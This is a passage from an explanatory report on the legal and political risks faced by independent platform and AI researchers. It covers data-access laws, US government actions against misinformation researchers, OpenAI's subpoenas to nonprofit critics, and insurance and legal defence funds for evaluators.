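The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group of US senators first introduced in December 2022, would also give researchers at universities and nonprofits a right to platform data. They would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, and platforms would have to provide data for approved projects under privacy and security rules. Congress has not passed the bill.

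Unlike Article 40, the bill would expressly protect researchers from legal liability for collecting data themselves, including with automated tools, if they followed privacy safeguards. Edelson had asked Congress for such a protection in 2021, while acknowledging that it would not directly give anyone data. An American group in AlgorithmWatch's position could have continued its project with much less fear of a lawsuit. Edelson would have gained less, because Facebook punished her by closing accounts, which does not require a legal claim.

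### Whether a right of access is enough

A right of access can provide data that outsiders could not collect themselves, such as how a platform ranks posts or what its own experiments found. It also addresses the privacy objection better than scraping does, because a regulator checks the safeguards in advance. Freelon, a professor who has done research with Meta, told WHYY that expecting complete access would be unreasonable, but that outsiders can still do valuable work by studying what a platform's systems produce.

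However, a researcher who relies on a company's data cannot easily tell whether it is complete. The NYU team found the 100,000 missing ads because its volunteers had recorded them independently. The targeting data that Facebook offered instead could not have revealed ads that Facebook had failed to record. One researcher interviewed by Mimizuka and colleagues requested one month of a politician's videos through TikTok's research interface and received 10, but the politician's profile showed 12. Researchers can make such checks only if they are also allowed to examine the platform themselves.

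Applying for data also tells the company, or a regulator, what the researcher is investigating. The company can then fix the problem before she measures it, which helps users but hides how long the problem lasted. It may also decide that the project does not qualify. Mimizuka and colleagues call this "independence by permission", a phrase from a study of Meta's research partnerships during the 2020 US election.

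Letting officials decide who gets access is safer than letting platforms decide, because officials usually have no sales to protect and must apply published criteria. But officials have their own biases. Under the American bill, an administration that disliked research on misinformation could pressure the agency that approves projects. Europe divides the power among national regulators that the Act requires to be independent, but Ireland's regulator makes the final decision for most of the big platforms. A bad decision denies a researcher only one source if researchers need approval just for private data, but it can end the project if they also need approval to collect what any user can see.

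Article 40 now extends to AI. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and the Act's strictest duties apply four months after designation. Researchers could use the private route to ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT affects elections or children. The public route will probably be less useful, because most chatbot conversations are private. Neither route gives anyone a right to test whether the model will produce dangerous instructions. Testing this still requires an account, which OpenAI can close.

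## Government action against misinformation researchers

An AI company's promise not to sue people who test its models does not bind a congressional committee, a federal grant agency or an immigration officer. Since 2023, Congress and federal agencies have acted against people who study false claims on social media. Many Republicans accuse these researchers of helping to censor Americans.

### Stanford and the University of Washington

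The Stanford Internet Observatory, a program that studied abuse of online platforms, worked with the University of Washington to track false claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. Their joint project, the Election Integrity Partnership, also reported posts to the platforms. By its own count it reported 4,832 web links during the 2020 election, of which the platforms removed 13% and labeled another 21%. Election officials could send it posts to examine, and critics saw the project as a way for officials to get Americans' speech taken down without ordering it themselves.

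On April 12, 2023, a House subcommittee led by Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, subpoenaed the Observatory's documents, according to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). In June, Jordan wrote to the Observatory that its research was itself "the censorship of disfavored speech". The committee also demanded documents from the University of Washington and interviewed Kate Starbird, who led the work there. America First Legal, a group co-founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, had also brought a private lawsuit, in which it called the project a mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program.

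The newsletter Platformer reported in June 2024 that the investigations and lawsuits had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. By then the Observatory's founding director had stepped back and Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. The Election Integrity Partnership said it would not work on future elections.

People disagree about why the Observatory shrank. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), from a later case about visas, says the Observatory lost its funding and leadership "under the weight of" the inquiry, the document demands and the litigation. But the judge took this background from a newspaper report and did not rule on the question. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory, and said that the Observatory's work on child safety would continue and that its founding grants were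 running out. Both explanations may be right, because a program has a harder time finding new donors while Congress is investigating it.

The University of Washington faced similar demands and, as a public university, also had to answer public-records requests. Its researchers still went on to study rumors about the 2024 election. Such research therefore remained possible, but the investigations made it burdensome enough that it depended on a university's willingness to continue.

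Neither university could easily have stopped Congress in court. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars courts from blocking a congressional subpoena that serves a legitimate legislative purpose, even if the recipient says the real purpose is to suppress speech. A recipient can refuse to comply and raise objections if Congress tries to punish the refusal as contempt, but few university lawyers would recommend doing so.

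### Cancelled grants and the Media Matters inquiry

On returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that described the previous administration's efforts against misinformation as pressure on platforms to suppress speech. In April the National Science Foundation said it would no longer support research meant to combat misinformation if that research could be used to infringe on Americans' speech. That month it cancelled hundreds of grants for work on misinformation and other subjects the administration opposed, such as diversity.

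Researchers had mixed success in court. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the foundation and two other agencies to restore grants that they had ended with form letters, but only to researchers at the University of California. In August a judge in New York refused similar help to a group of states. Later that month, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in a case about health research, that people who want cancelled grants back probably have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Researchers who win there may not be paid until long after their staff have left.

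The government has a stronger legal argument on grants than on subpoenas or visas. An administration can choose which research to pay for, and new administrations often have different priorities. The argument is weaker when an agency cancels a grant halfway through because it dislikes the view the research might support.

The FTC opened its inquiry into Media Matters in May 2025 and demanded documents about the group's dealings with advertisers and with other organisations that monitor online content. The FTC said it was investigating whether such groups had helped advertisers coordinate illegal boycotts. Companies can break competition law by agreeing not to buy from someone, so the FTC could properly investigate this, but publishing a report that persuades advertisers to leave is ordinary speech.

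Media Matters sued the FTC in June. On August 15 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the agency's demand, finding that the FTC had probably issued it in retaliation for the group's article about X. In October an appeals court declined to suspend her order. That court had already upheld an order protecting Media Matters from a similar investigation by the Texas attorney general. The rulings came quickly for litigation, but the group still had to pay lawyers to win them, and the FTC did not end its inquiry until the May 2026 settlement.

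### The visa policy

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would restrict visas for foreigners who were "complicit in censoring Americans". An internal memo listed examples, including threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms, fining the platforms and detaining their employees. Most of these are things only governments can do. The State Department first used the policy in July against Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice who had ordered X to shut down in Brazil, and against several of his colleagues and their families.

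In a cable dated December 2, the department extended the policy to people without any such power. It told consular officers to examine the résumés, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances of applicants for H-1B visas, which many technology workers use. The officers were to look for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, "trust and safety" (protecting users from abuse and illegal material) or combating misinformation. If they found any, they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. The government has acknowledged the cable but never released it.

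Three days later the European Commission fined X, partly for denying data to researchers. Under Secretary of State Sarah Rogers then sent Rubio a memo recommending that he respond to the fine by declaring two lawful permanent U.S. residents deportable. One was Imran Ahmed, the British chief executive of CCDH, who had no power to impose or lift the fine. Rubio declared him deportable on December 19.

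On December 23 Rubio barred Ahmed and four other people from entering the country and warned that he would expand the list if others did not "reverse course". Rogers explained the choices in a series of posts on X.

| Person | Position | What Rogers cited, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European commissioner | A 2024 letter reminding Elon Musk of X's duties under EU law |
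| Imran Ahmed | Chief executive, CCDH | The *Disinformation Dozen* report and support for the Digital Services Act |
| Clare Melford | Co-founder, Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites | A report on hate speech and the group's joining of an EU code on disinformation |
| Josephine Ballon | Co-founder, HateAid, which helps victims of online abuse in Germany | An interview on the television program *60 Minutes* |
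| Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | Co-founder, HateAid | A petition for researchers' access to platform data |

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had since become health secretary, was one of the dozen people named in CCDH's report. The last entry in the table should worry researchers most because it treats a request for data under European law as a contribution to censorship.

Melford learned from two automated emails that she could no longer travel to the United States. In a statement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, she said she had to cancel meetings with colleagues and funders and postpone work. Ahmed faced a greater risk because he lived in the country and the government could have detained him. He sued on December 24. Shortly after midnight, Judge Vernon Broderick barred federal officials from arresting or detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation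 bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). A February 2026 order kept that protection in place while the case continued, but the judge had not decided whether Ahmed was deportable.

### What researchers stopped doing

On March 9, 2026, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) sued Rubio and two other cabinet members. Researchers had formed the group in 2022, after Facebook's dispute with Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. Its members, about 500 in 47 countries, include CCDH and the Global Disinformation Index, and 30 to 40 are noncitizens living in the United States. On March 26, CITR asked the court to suspend the policy and filed seven declarations from researchers and advocates, according to the docket for *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* published by Hefter and Ligon (2026).

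An anonymous permanent resident, called Member A, swore that they had stopped traveling abroad for fear of not being let back in, and had missed CITR's 2025 meeting in Berlin for that reason. Member A had also limited their part in the coalition's public advocacy to work behind the scenes. Emma Briant, a British scholar of propaganda at the University of Notre Dame, swore that she censored her own writing and talks and weighed the risk of detention before accepting invitations to speak, even within the United States. "We all get the message," Briant told other internet researchers in *Defending Researchers*.

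CITR's director, Brandi Geurkink, stated under oath that noncitizen members had declined to put their names on the coalition's report about the state of their field, and that some had asked it to remove their names from its website. Many who still came to its events no longer signed in or kept a record of the group's work. The coalition had stopped holding events in the United States and planned to split its annual meeting into two, one abroad, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. It had also dropped plans for workshops to teach members how to get platform data.

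The complaint describes larger changes to the research itself, though its allegations are unsworn. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research alleged that Member A had moved to topics that seemed more politically neutral, and that a data scientist who built tools for detecting coordinated social media campaigns had reframed the work to avoid the topic of misinformation. It also alleged that a professor on an H-1B visa had held no public events to promote their book about disinformation, and that some members were too frightened to let the lawyers describe them even anonymously.

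These accounts show that the policy changed what some people did, but not how common such changes were, because the coalition's lawyers chose the witnesses to help win a case. The filings leave out anyone who was too frightened to be described, so the true number would be higher than they suggest. But members who carried on as before had little reason to come forward, so the filings could also overstate the share of members who changed.

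The sociologist Joanna Kempner tried to measure a similar effect among American health researchers in *The Chilling Effect* (2008). In 2003, members of Congress and a conservative lobbying group attacked grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), many of them for studies of sexual behavior or drug use. The House came within two votes of cancelling several grants. The NIH defended its decisions, and none of the researchers lost funding. Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers, and 82 answered her survey.

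About half of those surveyed said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications. This may not have changed their research, but it may have made it harder for the public to find. A quarter, or about 20 people, said they had dropped whole topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs. About a tenth said the attack had made them more determined to finish and publicize their work.

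Kempner's study is useful because the researchers kept their grants, so lost funding cannot explain why they changed course. But she had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been attacked, and some of them might have dropped topics too. Respondents may also have misjudged their own reasons, or answered the survey because the episode upset them. Her figures are decent evidence that political attacks lead a substantial minority of their targets to abandon topics, but the same rate cannot be assumed for misinformation researchers, who in 2025 faced cancelled grants and deportation as well as criticism.

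A better study would use grant applications, publications and conference programs to compare what people did before and after an attack with what similar researchers did over the same period. It would still miss projects that nobody proposed.

### The censorship argument and the court's answer

The government's concern about censorship has some merit. A few large companies decide what hundreds of millions of people can easily read. If a government asks a private group to report posts, and the companies remove them because they fear that government, the government has indirectly suppressed speech. Americans cannot vote out a European regulator that fines an American platform, and a nonprofit that lobbies for the fine helps bring it about.

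In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users claimed that US federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about elections and COVID-19. The Supreme Court rejected their request for an order against the officials because they had not shown that the officials' pressure, rather than the platforms' own rules, was likely to cause them future harm. The Court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

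*Trump visa policy chills free speech* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that government lawyer Zack Lindsey defended the visa policy before Judge James Boasberg at a hearing on May 13, 2026. Lindsey said the people targeted had worked for or with foreign governments, so the State Department had acted on their conduct and not their words. He added that people who merely argued for content moderation and had no link to a foreign government had nothing to fear. When Boasberg pressed him about the five people Rubio had actually sanctioned, Lindsey replied that he did not have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those cases.

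Among the private groups, HateAid was the government's best example because it has a formal role in a foreign government's regulatory system. It is a "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act, so platforms must prioritize its reports of illegal content, although they still decide what to remove. Ballon also sits on a council that advises the German regulator. Ahmed and Melford have a much weaker connection to foreign regulation, since their groups published research and tried to persuade companies and officials.

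On July 14 Boasberg suspended the policy. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment by punishing one side of a debate, since foreigners who wanted platforms to moderate less had no comparable reason to worry. He accepted that the government may exclude foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. He thought the Brazilian justice's action was of this kind and that Breton's case was at most a closer question. But the government had not linked any of the private researchers and nonprofit leaders to such use of state power. The cable's wording also covered far more people than those who worked with foreign governments.

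Congress had restricted the power Rubio was using. The immigration statute allows the secretary of state to exclude or deport a noncitizen whose presence would have serious foreign-policy consequences, but generally not for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. The secretary can override that protection only if he personally determines that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake, and he must notify four congressional committees. CITR alleged that Rubio had not notified them in time. Boasberg did not rule on that allegation or on whether the government could lawfully exclude any particular person.

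The government also said it had no single policy, only a visa rule from May and separate decisions about individuals, but statements by its own officials undermined this. Rubio wrote in his memo on Ahmed that the decision rested on the objectives announced in May, and Rogers had told Congress that Ahmed was a target of "our recent 3C sanctions policy", the department's name for the visa rule.

The ruling is preliminary, and the government had separately asked the court to dismiss the whole case, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). In late November, the suspension was still in force and Boasberg had not yet ruled on CITR's request to clarify it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). The institute, which represents CITR, mentioned no appeal.

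### What works against the state

If the government punishes a researcher for her findings, she can make a constitutional claim that she could not make against a company. The table shows how long the first court order took in five of the disputes.

| Government action | First court order against it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Ahmed, December 2025 | December 2025 | Two days |
| Cancelled science grants, April 2025 | June 2025, for University of California researchers only | About two months |
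| FTC demand to Media Matters, May 2025 | August 2025 | About three months |
| Visa policy applied to researchers, December 2025 | July 2026 | Nearly seven months |
| House subpoena to Stanford, April 2023 | None | |

Courts act fastest for an identifiable person who could soon be arrested. They are slower to help the many people who have changed their plans to avoid arrest, because a plaintiff must first prove that the fear is reasonable and has already caused harm. CITR caused part of the delay in the visa case by suing eleven weeks after the sanctions, but a small coalition needs time to find lawyers and persuade frightened people to testify.

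An association can sue when its members are afraid to. Boasberg let CITR proceed because the policy had damaged the coalition's own reports and events, and the coalition had spent money to keep them going. Its members did not have to become plaintiffs or wait for the government to try to deport them. This mattered because a federal appeals court had ruled in January that Mahmoud Khalil, a noncitizen facing deportation, had to raise his legal objections in the deportation process. Boasberg said CITR's case was different because the coalition could never take part in that process.

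Suing through an association has limits. CITR could not sue until it had suffered real damage. Boasberg also refused its request to bar the government from retaliating against people who took part in the case or using their information for immigration enforcement. He considered the risk of retaliation much smaller once he had suspended the policy, but the witnesses would be exposed again if a higher court reinstated it.

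The Supreme Court could also reject the form of relief Boasberg chose. Immigration law prevents lower courts from issuing broad injunctions against the use of its deportation provisions, so he instead issued a stay, which suspends a policy without ordering any official to do anything and protects everyone the policy covers, not just CITR's members. He could do so easily because an appeals court had approved such stays in deportation cases three weeks earlier.

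Funding from several sources protects a group against the loss of any one grant, and an agency cannot cancel a private foundation's gift. Varied funding helps less against investigations, which cost the same to answer regardless of who funds the group. The Observatory, for example, struggled even though it depended on private founding grants.

Because Melford and the founders of HateAid were based outside the United States, they avoided American detention and could go on publishing. Their groups could still lose American partners and donors. The State Department's plan for 2026–2030 promises financial and visa sanctions against what it considers censorship, and the government had already imposed financial sanctions on the Brazilian justice. Such sanctions can make banks outside the United States unwilling to serve the people sanctioned.

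### What AI evaluators have reason to fear

Every government action described here targeted research on social media or other research the administration opposed, and none was a response to a test of an AI model. CCDH had published research on ChatGPT, but the government's stated reasons for sanctioning Ahmed concerned vaccines, advertising and European regulation. When CITR announced its lawsuit, it argued that the rapid spread of AI made independent researchers more necessary. That argument supports protecting AI evaluators, but it is not evidence that anyone had punished them.

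The State Department's cable could still cover some of them. AI companies also employ people in compliance and in trust and safety, and an evaluator who checks whether a chatbot repeats false medical claims is arguably combating misinformation. If she holds an H-1B visa, she has much the same reason to worry as CITR's members. The stay covers her as well. Erickson Immigration Group's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers* (2026) quotes the order, which suspends the policy for any noncitizen doing such work.

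Auditors who test whether a model can help build a weapon are further from the argument over censorship than misinformation researchers are. Officials of either party might find their work useful, which may protect them for as long as officials still do. But the Defense Department's punishment of Anthropic shows that a dispute about AI can also provoke the government to retaliate, and a law requiring auditors to hold a licence would give officials another way to retaliate. Unlike most misinformation researchers, these auditors may also rely on the government for classified information about weapons, which it could withhold without giving a reason that a court would review.

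## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics, and how a defence is paid for

A company in a lawsuit can demand a critic's files without help from Congress. In August 2025 OpenAI began serving subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and at least seven had received one by October. OpenAI wanted the documents for its litigation with Elon Musk, though none of the nonprofits was a party to it. The recipients were advocacy groups, watchdogs and a grantmaking foundation, and OpenAI was not asking about tests of its models. The episode is therefore good evidence of what an AI company can demand from outsiders and what it costs them to respond, but weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an evaluator.

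### What OpenAI asked for

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and early donor, had sued to stop the restructuring. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a campaign of attacks that included a "fake takeover bid". A federal judge let those claims proceed in August, according to Malay Mail (2025), so OpenAI could legitimately look for evidence that others had helped Musk. Musk had also approached Mark Zuckerberg about financing the bid, according to Rogelberg (2025), which gave OpenAI a reason to ask about Meta.

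Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California bill that requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, one addressed to Encode and the other to him personally. A sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that the process server had phoned ahead and that deputies often serve papers part-time.

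Kwon also posted the nine requests to Encode, which appear in full in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned Encode's ties to Musk, and two of those also named Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. A sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three went beyond Musk and his bid, seeking the identity of every funder, with the date and amount of each contribution; all documents about OpenAI's governance; and all documents about SB 53, which the California legislature was still debating at the time.

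Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' practices. He and his organisation received 15-page subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee, has publicly described the role of four recipients in the Musk case, and the table lists them. Page is a former litigator who had worked with several of the groups on an open letter.

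| Recipient | Requests that went beyond Musk | Had it filed a brief in the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | All funders, OpenAI's governance, SB 53 | Yes |
| The Midas Project | All funders, OpenAI's governance, possible investments in OpenAI | No |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | All funders, OpenAI's governance, two other California bills | No |
| Ekō, a campaigning group | All funders, OpenAI's governance | No |

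The Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the San Francisco Foundation also received subpoenas. The San Francisco Foundation was asking California's attorney general to protect the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that OpenAI had asked for everything the foundation had about the company's structure and governance. She said the foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

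### How the demands ended

Encode objected in writing and refused to hand over any documents. In US federal court, an objection like this suspends the duty to produce documents until the requesting party gets a court order. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that discovery had since closed. Johnston's lawyer told him that he did not have to produce everything, and as of October he had not done so.

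The court restricted OpenAI's discovery on a narrower point. A judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's bid said in August that the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was pursuing. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on August 29 a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery about the bid and any role Meta had played in it had to wait. That reasoning weakened the request about bids and much of the reason for asking about Zuckerberg, but it did not settle whether OpenAI could demand a list of donors or messages about a bill.

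Encode would have had a strong argument against those two requests. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members, because exposure would deter people from joining. The federal appeals court for California applied similar reasoning to a dispute between private parties in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). It held that people challenging a ballot measure could not obtain the internal messages of the campaign behind it unless they showed that the messages were highly relevant and that the information was unavailable elsewhere. An evaluator could use the same argument to protect its discussions with allies about a law, but the argument would be less useful for protecting test data.

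The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). A jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI the following May, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

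### Whether OpenAI's explanation fits

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode had filed an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party, supporting some of Musk's arguments. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Kwon wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that this, along with the brief, raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He said other groups, some of them newly formed, had also campaigned against the restructuring. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the critics of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders.

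Some of this is reasonable. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so he did have a connection to AI safety groups. If OpenAI suspected a hidden donor, a denial alone would not have ruled one out. Both sides were also litigating aggressively. Process servers and investigators working for Musk tried 11 times to serve a subpoena on a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. OpenAI's suspicion of Musk seems sincere, since Kwon was still asking two attorneys general to investigate him in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

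But the suspicion does not explain why the requests were so broad. One of them already covered any money Musk or his companies had given Encode "directly or indirectly". OpenAI might have wanted Encode's full donor list to check its answer, but it could have proposed that only its outside lawyers see the list. Page also pointed out that Encode's brief had included information about its funding.

The request about SB 53 is harder to defend. It covered everything Encode had on the bill and mentioned Musk only as one example. Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard and that lawyers then negotiate a narrower set. That may work between two large companies, but a small nonprofit has to find a lawyer to do the negotiating. OpenAI also had an interest in the bill. It had urged the governor to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement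 with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Encode's messages to legislators would have been useful to OpenAI's lobbyists even if they contained nothing about Musk. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill, only suggested ways to harmonize it with other standards.

Page argued that the recipients had little in common except their campaigns against the restructuring. This is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because Kwon suspected Musk was behind those campaigns. OpenAI would probably have chosen similar targets whether it wanted to find Musk's allies or frighten its critics. OpenAI also didn't punish everyone who opposed it. PICO California, a community organizing network in a coalition that scrutinised the restructuring, later received $450,000 from OpenAI's nonprofit parent. PICO's director told the Chronicle that the grant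 put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That became less convincing when Kwon defended the subpoenas as routine, although Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected that "this doesn't seem great". Most likely, OpenAI really did suspect Musk but also asked for material it had no good reason to see. The subpoenas burdened its critics even if nobody at the company intended to silence them.

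### What an evaluator could be asked for

A company could often justify subpoenaing an evaluator more easily than OpenAI could justify its requests to Encode. If a family sued an AI company over dangerous advice from its chatbot and relied on an evaluator's report about that model, the company would have a fair claim to the evaluator's test data, as the tobacco companies did to Irving Selikoff's. It would have a weaker claim to the evaluator's emails with legislators or its list of donors.

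The most sensitive documents may be notes of conversations with people inside the company. *The OpenAI Files*, a report that The Midas Project helped publish, drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and the requests to Johnston covered those records. An evaluator can reduce the risk to its sources by deciding in advance which notes it needs to keep and by not promising more confidentiality than the law allows. It has to decide what to keep before a dispute begins, because destroying relevant documents once litigation is expected can lead to penalties.

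In 2021, the facial recognition company Clearview AI came closer to targeting research. It had built its product by copying billions of photographs from the internet, and people whose faces it had collected were suing it under an Illinois privacy law. Clearview subpoenaed two transparency groups, Open the Government and Lucy Parsons Labs, and the researcher Freddy Martinez, whose public-records requests had helped reveal how police used its product. It sought their communications with journalists, among other things.

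Clearview had less need for outsiders' files than OpenAI did. OpenAI was alleging that Musk had orchestrated a campaign, and other people's messages might have helped prove it. The Illinois litigation was mainly about whether Clearview had unlawfully collected people's biometric data, and the best evidence of that was Clearview's own records. Martinez and the two groups had investigated an AI company from outside and published what they found, though they had not tested the software's accuracy. An evaluator who shares findings with reporters could expect a similar demand.

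### Buying insurance

A recipient needs a lawyer even to refuse a subpoena safely. The anti-SLAPP laws that let CCDH seek its legal fees generally do not help, because the company has made no claim against the recipient that a judge could strike. Federal rules do let a judge order the side that issued an unduly burdensome subpoena to pay the recipient's costs, but the recipient must first pay a lawyer to request that order. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin told Field that this had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Evaluators cannot count on finding free lawyers, since many large law firms represent technology companies and generally cannot act against their own clients without consent.

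Johnston tried to buy insurance after he received the subpoenas. Every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. His organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. This is one person's account. Insurers are understandably reluctant to cover someone already in a dispute, but they could have excluded that dispute and covered his future work, and apparently none offered to.

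An evaluator would usually need media liability insurance, which covers claims such as defamation, or professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in its work. The insurer pays for lawyers and any damages above a deductible, up to a limit. Suppose the hypothetical group from the first section, which has a 5% chance each year of needing a $600,000 defence, paid $40,000 a year for a policy with a $25,000 deductible. The insurer would expect to pay out 0.05 × $575,000, or $28,750 a year, and would keep the rest of the premium for expenses and profit. The group would pay more than its average loss, but a suit would cost it $25,000 instead of forcing it to close.

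That calculation holds only if the policy covers the suit and has a high enough limit. If the insurer paid at most $250,000, the group would still owe $350,000. Many policies count legal fees toward the limit, so a company that prolongs a case can use up the insurance before trial.

Policies also commonly exclude deliberate lawbreaking and some or all claims for breach of contract. The contract exclusion is important for an evaluator who knowingly runs tests that a company's terms forbid. Some policies pay for responding to a subpoena, while others do not count a subpoena as a claim because nobody is seeking damages from the recipient.

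Timing is another common problem, because many of these policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, even if the evaluator published the disputed report years earlier. If she stops paying, or the insurer declines to renew after a controversial report, she may lose protection for everything she has already published, though she can sometimes buy an extension. She should buy the first policy before publishing anything a company is likely to contest, because the application will ask about disputes she already expects.

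The insurer may also want to settle when the evaluator does not. Some policies limit what the insurer will pay if the evaluator rejects a settlement the insurer recommends. If the company offers to drop its suit in return for a retraction, accepting would cost the insurer little, but the evaluator would have to withdraw a finding she believes is correct.

### Relying on a university

A university employee may not need her own insurance policy, because universities often indemnify their staff, meaning they promise to pay legal costs and damages arising from work done as part of the job. A large university can pay for a $600,000 defence much more easily than a two-person group can, and it already employs lawyers.

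The university usually decides whether the work qualifies and how to respond. Students, visiting researchers and unpaid collaborators may not be covered, and an academic probably isn't covered when she tests a chatbot for a company she runs on the side. Betty Dong withdrew her paper after a university lawyer told her that the university would not defend the authors. A researcher should therefore get the promise in writing before publication. It should say whether it covers subpoenas, whether it continues after the researcher leaves, and whether she can choose her own lawyer if her interests and the university's diverge.

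Climate scientist Michael Mann needed separate lawyers for this reason in 2011. The American Tradition Institute, a group critical of climate science, was using Virginia's public-records law to seek emails from his years at the University of Virginia. The university agreed to let the group's lawyers review disputed emails under a confidentiality order. Mann, who had moved to another university, persuaded a judge to let him intervene, and the university then reopened the agreement. The Virginia Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the university could withhold the emails.

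### Asking a funder to pay

An independent evaluator can ask the foundation that funds its research to promise to cover its legal costs as well. For example, the foundation might agree to pay up to $500,000 if a company sues the evaluator over work done under the grant. Because the foundation would owe nothing in most years, it could make this promise to several evaluators without setting aside the full amount for each.

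Grant agreements often do the opposite and make the grantee responsible for losses it causes the foundation. A useful promise to cover the grantee's legal costs would still apply to old reports after the grant ends, because a company may sue months or years later. It would also have to specify who decides whether to settle. Otherwise, the foundation could pressure the evaluator to give up in order to save money. A foundation that sees only the total legal bill may not notice that the company was trying to make the evaluator give up.

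A foundation that pays for an evaluator's defence may also become a target. OpenAI asked its critics to identify every funder, and it subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, itself a funder. A company that learns who is paying can demand documents from that funder or complain to its board. An evaluator that relies on one foundation for both its budget and its defence could lose both. Pooled funding for evaluations would reduce that dependence, but it would pay for legal help only if the donors agreed to that.

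### Legal defence funds

A legal defence fund uses donations to give legal help to people in a particular field. Supporters of Michael Mann founded the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in 2011 to help pay for his lawyers in the dispute over his emails. It now gives climate scientists free legal advice, helps them find lawyers and publishes guides to public-records laws. A scientist who receives a threatening letter early in a dispute may only need a lawyer to explain that she can refuse part of the request, as Johnston's lawyer did.

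The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which began in 2023 with initial funding from Google, helps pay for lawyers for people who face legal trouble for finding and reporting security flaws in good faith. It does not represent people itself, and it looks for cases that would serve the public interest. An AI evaluator who finds a way to extract private data from a chatbot would probably be doing security research, but one who tests whether the chatbot gives biased medical advice may not be. Google also develops AI models, so an evaluator in a dispute with Google would want to know that donors have no say in which cases the fund supports.

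A fund can help someone who could never have bought insurance, such as a student or an amateur. But while an insurer must pay a claim that meets the policy's terms, a fund can refuse to help because it is short of money or doubts the applicant's methods. An evaluator therefore cannot safely publish a risky report counting on a fund to defend it. Funds also mainly pay for lawyers, so she may have to pay any damages herself.

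Suppose twenty groups like the hypothetical one created their own fund, and each paid in its average loss of $30,000 a year. They would collect $600,000, enough for one defence, but the chance of two or more suits in the first year would be about 26%. If each group paid $60,000, the fund could defend two suits, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. Since $60,000 is 15% of each group's budget, the groups would need outside donors to afford it.

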